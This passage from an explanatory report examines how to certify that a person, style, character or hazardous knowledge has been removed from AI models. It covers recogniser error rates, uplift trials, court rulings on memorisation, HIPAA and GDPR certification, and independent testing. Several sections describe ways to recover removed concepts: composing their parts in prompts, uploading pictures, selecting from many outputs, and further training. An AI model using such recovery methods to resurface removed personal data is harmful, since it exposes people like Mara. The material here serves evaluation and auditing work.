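A proof of process could support the claim *never used* far better than testing the model with any number of prompts. But like retraining, it covers only the files the developer listed for removal, so even a flawless proof would not reveal a page the developer overlooked, such as the former colleague's blog post.

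## Concepts that are not people

When a developer claims to have removed Mara, an assessor who is unsure whether a picture shows her can compare it with her, because she exists outside the model. Developers also claim to have removed painters' styles, copyrighted characters, sexual imagery and knowledge of dangerous biology. For these, the assessor must first decide what counts as the concept. The anonymity test gives no guidance on that, because it concerns information about an identifiable individual. The rest of the test could still apply. Once someone has defined what counts as removing Van Gogh's style, an assessor can ask which means people are reasonably likely to use to recover it and whether their chance of success is insignificant.

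### A program that recognises the concept

Researchers usually use a recogniser, a program trained on labelled pictures, to decide whether a new picture contains the concept. It is fast, and two assessors who use the same program on the same pictures get the same answer.

For Van Gogh's style, that answer depends heavily on the labels. His early paintings of Dutch peasants are dark and brown, while those of his last years have the thick, swirling strokes most people associate with him. A recogniser trained on the late work would probably pass a model that could still imitate the early work. The French painter Maurice de Vlaminck admired Van Gogh and borrowed from his brushwork. If the cleaned model produces a landscape in Vlaminck's manner and the recogniser flags it, art historians could argue that the flag was right or that it was wrong.

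Small errors can also decide the result. Let s be the true share of pictures in the removed style, t the share of those that the recogniser catches, and f the share of other pictures that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = s × t + (1 − s) × f

Suppose t is 90%, f is 2%, and the recogniser flags 3% of the cleaned model's pictures. Solving for s gives about 1.1%, so some of the style seems to remain. But if the model draws many landscapes like Vlaminck's and f is really 3%, s is zero. The assessor measures f on a chosen set of other painters, so the choice of painters alone can change the result from a fail to a pass.

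The same problem affects sexual imagery. A detector that counts exposed body parts may flag a leaflet about breastfeeding and miss a plainly sexual picture in which everyone is dressed. The recovery rates for styles and nudity in extraction tests depend on programs of this kind.

### A list of protected works

For a copyrighted character such as Spider-Man, the rights holder could supply a list of comics and films. The assessor would then check whether the cleaned model produces anything too close to those works. The list is finite, anyone can inspect it, and the developer can use it as a forget set.

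It is hard to decide when an output is too close to an existing work. American copyright law asks whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no program can decide this comprehensively. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not with another. A program that compared each output with the listed pictures might pass a picture of Spider-Man in a new pose, even though people would easily recognise him. It might also fail a parody that the law allows. Retraining without the listed works might not help, since CommonCanvas learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs.

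A list is even less useful for a style. Copyright protects particular paintings but not the ideas in them. A model could avoid copying any of a living painter's works and still keep producing new pictures in her style, which may be what she objects to. Items can also leave the list without any change in the model's weights, as the first Mickey Mouse films did when they entered the American public domain in 2024.

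A developer might argue that a listed work did not cause a suspicious picture because a model retrained without that work produces a similar one. This resembles the EDPB's comparison of models with and without Mara's data. The argument could matter in court, since independent creation is a defence to infringement. Bogen and colleagues call it tempting but incorrect, because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data. The rights holder could make the opposite argument, that leaving the work out changed the picture. They find this somewhat more convincing but also flawed, because training involves chance.

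### How much the model helps

The concern with hazardous knowledge is what somebody could do with the model's help. Researchers call this help uplift, and define it as the share of people who succeed at a task with the model minus the share who succeed with whatever they would have used instead.

To measure uplift for dangerous biology, an assessor might give two groups of 50 novices the same written planning exercise. Both groups can search the web, but only one can use the cleaned model. If six people with the model and five without it produce a workable plan, the uplift is two percentage points. Of the three substitutes, this is the closest to the anonymity test because it accounts for what people can already find elsewhere.

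However, uplift can give the wrong answer about whether a concept has been removed. If a textbook passage is easy to find online, a model that recites it word for word adds little and passes, even though the developer removed nothing. A model trained without any dangerous text could fail because it explains search results well and corrects mistakes in a novice's plan. The result also depends on who takes part, since an expert who lacks one step may gain far more than a novice who lacks twenty.

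Small effects are also hard to measure. In the example, chance alone could move the two-point difference by about 12 points either way. The assessor would need more than 20,000 people in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of one in 1,000 and two in 1,000, a difference that could matter a great deal for a weapon. Researchers therefore often rely on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Bogen and colleagues describe its scores as a proxy for unsafe knowledge. A model that does badly on the questions might still help someone carry out a plan.

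A recogniser seems the most workable basis for a certificate, provided that the certificate includes the recogniser itself, its threshold and the borderline examples on which people disagreed. The certificate would then show only that this recogniser rarely finds the concept in the model's output. A formal proof of absence would need an even more exact rule, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real-world harms may not have one.

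### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Image models can combine things from their training pictures to draw something that appears in none of them, such as a giraffe in a raincoat. The same ability can bring back a removed concept. After a developer erases Spider-Man, the model can still draw red and blue costumes, cobwebs, full-face masks and acrobats. A user who describes how these fit together may get Spider-Man again. Bogen and colleagues explain that to prevent this by removal, the developer might have to remove everything related to comic books, spiders, the two colours and the human form, which would ruin the model for many other purposes.

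Successful removal destroys the model's record of which parts belong together, so the user has to list them in the prompt. This suggests checking the pictures for details that the user did *not* supply. If someone types "an acrobat in red and blue" and the pictures regularly include black webbing, large white eyes and a spider on the chest, those details came from the model. If the prompt listed all of them, the pictures are poor evidence that the model had kept the character.

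An uploaded picture can supply nearly everything an image model lacks about a removed concept. A prompt can likewise give a language model the missing text, as in O'Brien and colleagues' test of filtered models. Bogen and colleagues cite the term "ununlearning" for removed knowledge that returns this way.

### A likeness from a description

Suppose Mara's former partner describes her to the cleaned image model, giving her age, curly dark hair, narrow face and the scar through her left eyebrow, and one of the pictures looks strikingly like her. This could mean the model still holds information about her, or only that his description was good.

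Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 yes-or-no answers, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If the description fits one person in 33,000, it supplies about 15 of those answers and still fits roughly 240,000 people. A model that holds nothing about Mara is no more likely to draw her than any of the others. But her former partner can add up to ten more answers by picking the best of 1,000 pictures, and he adds more whenever he corrects the description and tries again. An assessor should therefore treat the whole session, including his choices and corrections, as the prompt.

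The assessor could test the model with something like a police line-up. They would find 19 volunteers who fit the same description as Mara and whose photographs were not in the training data, then generate 200 pictures from that description and keep them all. A face-recognition program would match each picture to whichever of the 20 people it most resembles. If the model holds nothing about Mara, she should be the best match for about ten pictures. If she is the best match for 80, the model almost certainly still holds something about her. A count modestly above ten would mean little, because some faces attract more matches than others. A count near ten would not prove that nothing is left.

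A model can therefore satisfy *no longer holds* and still fail *no longer shows*. If the likeness comes entirely from the description, there is nothing left in the model to remove. The developer could only block such pictures, for example by refusing to make realistic images of private people from detailed descriptions of their faces.

### What courts have found in the weights

Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether a trained model contains a work, which is close to deciding whether a model still contains one after an attempt to remove it. Their rulings concern particular photographs, lyrics and melodies, so they do not settle whether a model contains a style or a field of knowledge.

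In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of a connection to the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The court still had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures, and on 4 November 2025 Smith (2025) held that it was not. The judge accepted that training on the pictures had altered the weights, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

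The finding is weak evidence about what models store. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that both sides agreed the weights store no visual information from the training pictures, so the judge did not have to choose between rival extraction tests. If the finding applied to every image model, a certificate that Getty's pictures were no longer in the weights would be worthless, because it would have been true before any removal. The ruling does not help a developer claim *never used*, since the judge noted evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works. Blocking the prompts, which is suppression, was enough to end the dispute over outputs. Getty went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

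A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about language models. GEMA, which represents music rights holders, had shown that very simple prompts made OpenAI's models return recognisable song lyrics. The court held that any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible, even indirectly, is a reproduction (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It did not matter whether the weights stored the lyrics as they were or merely "reflected" them. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg regulator's view that language models store only patterns between tokens, although the regulator was interpreting a different law.

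Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court barred OpenAI from reproducing nine lyrics in its model or the model's outputs, with fines of up to €250,000. An online case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter should not be enough to support a claim of removal, because the lyrics would still be in the model, but unlearning might be enough. The court inferred what the model contained from its outputs, and MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* suggests that unlearning methods have significant implications for that reasoning. However, unlearned text often returns after further training. The case involved only simple prompts, but the court's broad definition of reproduction could also cover lyrics that take much more effort to recover. The GDPR, by contrast,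 limits its test to means that people are reasonably likely to use.

The same court applied its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when it ordered the AI music company Suno to pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that if an output reproduced the original melody, the music could only have come from the model. As with Spider-Man's webbing, this inference relies on a detail that the user did not supply. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a copy.

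Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The court answered that suggestive prompts can steer a model, but that repeating an identical prompt does not, because the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but repetition also makes a coincidental match more likely, so the argument is stronger for a long melody than for a short phrase. The court accepted one output per work as sufficient proof, so in Munich a single convincing reproduction could outweigh thousands of clean tests from a developer claiming removal.

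According to The Freelance, the Suno ruling directly contradicts the London one. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, written about GEMA's earlier case, explains the split better, since it points out that the courts saw very different evidence about prompting and that the two countries define reproduction differently. Legal scholars disagree too. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* describes the Munich view as prevailing and names Leistner and Antoine as dissenters. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the Munich court misunderstood machine learning and was wrong to call memorisation reproduction.

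The EU Court of Justice could settle the question for the EU but may avoid it in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the Court, recommended that it reject the questions about training, on the grounds that there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles and that training is not an "online use" of them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless considers that training involves acts of reproduction, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

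Szpunar wants the Court to rule on articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering, and he thinks retrieving them can infringe publishers' rights. Removing an article from the weights would be no defence there, because the service supplies the text to the model again each time someone asks.

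## Who could issue a certificate, and for how long

American hospitals already use something like a removal certificate. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, a hospital may treat patient records as de-identified once a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the reasons. The EU has privacy seals for how companies handle personal data. Neither scheme was designed for trained models, but anyone creating a scheme to certify Mara's removal could learn from both.

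### An expert who signs for a very small risk

The expert must know generally accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information unidentifiable. HHS, the US health department, says no particular degree or licence is required, so the regulator would look at the expert's training and experience. The expert judges whether an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The regulator can ask to see the methods and results.

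For each detail in a patient's record, HHS suggests asking whether it stays the same over time, whether it also appears in a source that gives names, and how far it sets the patient apart. A blood glucose reading changes from test to test and rarely appears in public, while a birth date never changes and appears in public registers. The risk also depends on what the source with names costs. In HHS's example, the voter register is free in North Carolina but costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same file may be riskier in North Carolina. If the expert can't find out how many people share a patient's details, a cautious choice is to assume that nobody else does and delete the record.

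HHS gives no number for a "very small" risk, because data that is safe with one recipient may be risky with another. The anticipated recipients are the customers if an image model is hosted, and everyone, including Mara's former partner, if its weights are open.

HIPAA doesn't require an expiry date, but some experts set one. They estimate how quickly computing power and available information will change, then choose how long the data should stay protected. After that period, an expert has to check whether further releases, such as the next monthly report, need stronger protection. According to HHS, expiry does not imply that data already released has become unsafe. That is reasonable, but expiry doesn't show that the old copies are still safe either.

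A hospital can avoid hiring an expert by using the Safe Harbor method and deleting 18 kinds of detail about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates more precise than a year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
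- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

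A list like this is easy to follow and check, but a model's weights have no fields for names or photographs. A developer could apply the list to the training data instead. Deleting every full-face photograph would probably ruin the model's ability to draw faces, and might still leave a picture of Mara from behind, in her red jacket at the harbour race.

### What a European seal covers

Articles 42 and 43 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) let companies apply for certificates and seals. A regulator or an accredited certification body issues them, using criteria that a regulator or the EDPB has approved. Article 43 requires certification bodies to have appropriate expertise in data protection. For Mara's case, they would also need people who can attack a model. Article 42 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires applicants to give the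 certifier all the information and access it needs.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2018 on certification and identifying certification criteria* (2018) describe certification as an independent party's statement about processing operations, meaning things a company does with personal data. A finished model is a file, so it doesn't fit this description well. It fits even less well if the removal has made the whole model anonymous, because the GDPR then no longer applies to the model and there is no processing of personal data to certify. But anonymising data is itself processing under the EDPB's 2026 draft, so a certificate could cover the developer's removal procedure.

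The 2018 guidelines also require a seal to cover something meaningful to the people who rely on it. In the EDPB's example, a bank may certify its secure log-in, which customers understand, but not the front end of its website alone, because customers couldn't tell which services the seal covered. Similarly, Mara would learn almost nothing from a seal for a text encoder, but one for the complete picture service might be useful. The Board adds that "what is not known cannot be part of the assessment", which would exclude any page about Mara that the developer never found.

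Europrivacy is a seal for many kinds of data processing. The EDPB approved the seal's first criteria in October 2022 and a revised version in its *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026). According to Europrivacy, the scheme is based on ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The criteria cover the right to erasure, and applicants must confirm receipt of people's requests and keep dated records of them.

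Europrivacy once had extra checks for particular technologies, but the Board never approved them and the revised version omits them. The Board also approves only the criteria, not the methods for evaluating whether a company meets them. A developer could therefore earn the seal for handling Mara's request correctly even if its model still drew her face.

### Standards that stop short of a removal test

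ISO/IEC 27559 (2022) is an international de-identification standard that sets out a framework for managing re-identification risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published SP 800-188 (2023), which advises government agencies on de-identifying datasets and testing them with re-identification studies, and SP 800-226 (2025), which explains how to evaluate claims of differential privacy. These documents could help an assessor examine the training data or a claimed ε, but none of them sets a pass mark for removing a person from an existing model. No other recognised standard seems to set one either.

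The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Marino and colleagues identify six ways unlearning could help developers comply with the Act: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks on confidential data, undoing data poisoning, reducing other risks from generated outputs, and respecting copyright. They ask policymakers to clarify the legal requirements and researchers to close the technical gaps.

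A standard for one of these uses might not help Mara. For example, a developer trying to improve accuracy may need to unlearn only some of the wrongly labelled examples, and Marino and colleagues think this use needs no privacy guarantee. Resisting attacks on confidential data is closest to her concern, but that duty applies mainly to high-risk systems and the most powerful general models.

### Certifying the result or the process

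In *Anonymization and Risk*, Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016) argue that the law should regulate how carefully organisations release data instead of focusing on whether the result is anonymous. Their model is data security law, which expects companies to assess risks regularly, use reasonable safeguards and respond to breaches, and tolerates some harm if they have done so.

They give two main reasons. Nobody can reliably predict what else an attacker will know, so estimates of protection are unreliable. Re-identification also usually happens in secret, so a failure may not come to light for years, if ever. It is easier to check that an organisation took the right precautions. As an example of such precautions, they describe how the retailer Overstock ran a $1 million contest like Netflix's using synthetic data and a secure cloud system, without giving contestants its customers' data.

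But a good process depends on the people who carry it out. In *Comments on FPF Seattle Open Data Draft Report*, Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) objected to a proposal that city officials make flexible, risk-based decisions about releasing data. They thought it unreasonable to expect such decisions from managers without statistical training or privacy expertise.

Checking a process can also miss a bad product. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the implants, but had to act on evidence that they might not meet legal requirements.

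For models, the choice depends on which claim the developer makes. Only evidence about the process can support *never used*, but Mara also needs somebody to test the model, in case the developer overlooked a photograph. A certificate should report the process evidence and the test results separately, and its title shouldn't overstate either. Rubinstein and Hartzog consider almost every use of "anonymous" for a dataset misleading, and the title "Mara removed" would also claim too much. A title such as "No recognisable face in 10,000 attempts, December 2026" would be more accurate.

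### Fixed tests or testers who adapt

A fixed set of tests, like HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, costs little and lets people compare models, but developers can train their removal methods against the same attacks. Testers who adapt, like the expert in HIPAA's other method, can follow up a partial success or try a new technique, but their results depend on skill and are harder to compare.

A sensible scheme would put every model through the same published tests, then a secret set, and then testing by a team with a stated budget of queries, computing time and access to the weights. The certificate would have to include that budget.

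### One person or the whole model

A certificate for the whole model would protect people who never asked for removal, and the company building an advertising tool would prefer it. But under the Board's 2024 opinion, a model that has memorised even one person would not qualify, so an honest certifier could rarely issue such a certificate for a large model trained on the web.

A certificate for Mara alone answers her request and is more realistic than one covering thousands of people. Testing a model for that many people would be expensive, even if they shared the cost of some tests, because each person would still need a separate result.

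If a public register listed individual certificates by name, it would reveal that Mara had asked for removal and give attackers a list of people to look for. The register could instead show the model version, the tests and a reference number that only Mara and the certifier could connect to her. The advertising company could then see that the developer had removed somebody, but not whom.

### Expiry and withdrawal

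GDPR certificates last at most three years, but the criteria behind them can be much older. Europrivacy certifiers may finish current applications under the 2022 criteria until the end of 2026, and the EDPB expects the last of those certificates to expire by the end of 2029. Updating criteria this slowly may be acceptable for checking how a company answers letters, but attacks on models develop far too quickly for it.

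Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone will publish an attack that recovers Mara from the cleaned model. The chance that the certificate is still correct is about 83% after six months and 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, after three years. To keep that chance above 90%, the certificate would have to expire after three months. The 3% is invented and nobody knows the real figure, but a certifier could estimate it from how long earlier removal methods lasted.

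Some events should prompt a new test before a certificate expires. The EDPB says that a security incident may require an organisation to reassess anonymity if its assessment relied on keeping certain information secret. A leak of the original weights would be such an incident. A certificate should also identify the exact file the certifier tested, so that it doesn't automatically cover compressed or further-trained versions.

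Under the GDPR, the certifier must withdraw a certificate when the criteria are no longer met, and a regulator can order it to do so. If the model is hosted, the developer can then protect Mara quickly by blocking the attack or switching the model off, which affects every customer at once, including her former partner. If the scheme's contract required the developer to do this within a day of withdrawal, the certificate would come close to giving her continuing protection.

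Withdrawing a certificate doesn't change model weights that people have already downloaded. Withdrawal warns Mara and stops careful companies from adopting the model, and the advertising company may replace its copy. But her former partner can ignore the notice and keep using his copy exactly as before. A certificate for open weights should therefore depend on much tougher tests before release, and should state that it describes the model on one date. For the same reason, an expiry date on such a certificate works like HIPAA's and can control only later releases.

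### Who pays, and who is liable

If the developer chooses and pays the certifier, a strict certifier may lose business. The EDPB warns that cutting the depth of an evaluation to save money makes the certificate less significant. Developers could also shop around. If each certifier independently had a 10% chance of passing a bad model, a developer that quietly tried five would have a 41% chance of at least one pass.

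Registering every test before it starts would expose this tactic. A stronger remedy would have developers pay into a common fund and a regulator assign the certifiers. The regulator could issue certificates itself, but the EDPB points out that it must then avoid conflicts with its investigation and enforcement work. For example, a regulator that had certified Mara's removal might be reluctant to find that she was still in the model.

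A certificate does not reduce the developer's own responsibility under the GDPR, although regulators must consider approved certification when they decide on a fine. Regulators can also fine a certification body for breaching its duties. Mara has less recourse against a careless certifier, because the GDPR's right to compensation is against controllers and processors, so she would probably have to sue under national law. The Court of Justice likewise left it to national law whether the certifier was liable to PIP's patients. A scheme could solve this by requiring certifiers to carry insurance and accept liability to the person named in the certificate.

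### Researchers who test a certificate

Outsiders are likely to find many of the errors, and some risk prosecution for doing so. Section 171 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. Defences include preventing crime, acting under a legal duty and acting in the public interest.

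Section 172 adds a defence for people who test whether de-identification works. They must reasonably believe that re-identifying the data is in the public interest, and must not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress. They must also notify the Information Commissioner or the responsible controller without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible.

It is unclear whether an unlearned model counts as de-identified data. If it does, a certifier working for the developer has the developer's consent to test it, while an independent researcher who doubts the certificate must rely on a legal defence. This arrangement is less severe than the Australian proposal that Culnane and colleagues criticised, but it still favours the tester the developer chose. A certification scheme could remove much of the imbalance by requiring developers to consent in advance to good-faith testing and by overriding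 any ban on such testing in their terms of service.

Paying outsiders for successful attacks would attract more testers, but a public reward for recovering Mara's face would encourage strangers to generate pictures of her. The developer could instead include volunteers in the training data, remove them with the same procedure, and offer rewards for recovering their faces. If a tester succeeded, that would cast doubt on every removal made with that procedure. If all the testers failed, that would be weaker evidence that Mara had been removed, because her photographs might be harder to find or remove than the volunteers'.

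### Deleting the model instead

The FTC has sometimes avoided the question of removal by making companies delete whole models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with their biometric information, and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

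These orders don't require a test of what the weights contain, because the FTC has to establish only that the company used the data improperly and then deleted what it built. A sworn statement also makes a named person accountable for the claim, and a removal certificate could do the same.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, argue that the remedy should match the seriousness of the harm, with targeted unlearning for some cases and deletion of the whole model for others. They would use filters for everyday safety and reserve the more rigorous unlearning methods for legally significant requests, because those methods leave a record that an auditor can check. They also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability.

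On that approach, a regulator would be unlikely to order a developer to delete a model trained on billions of pictures because of 40 photographs of Mara. It might if the developer had ignored thousands of requests or knowingly obtained false certificates. The threat of deletion could make developers take certification more seriously, but an order can cover only the copies a developer controls.
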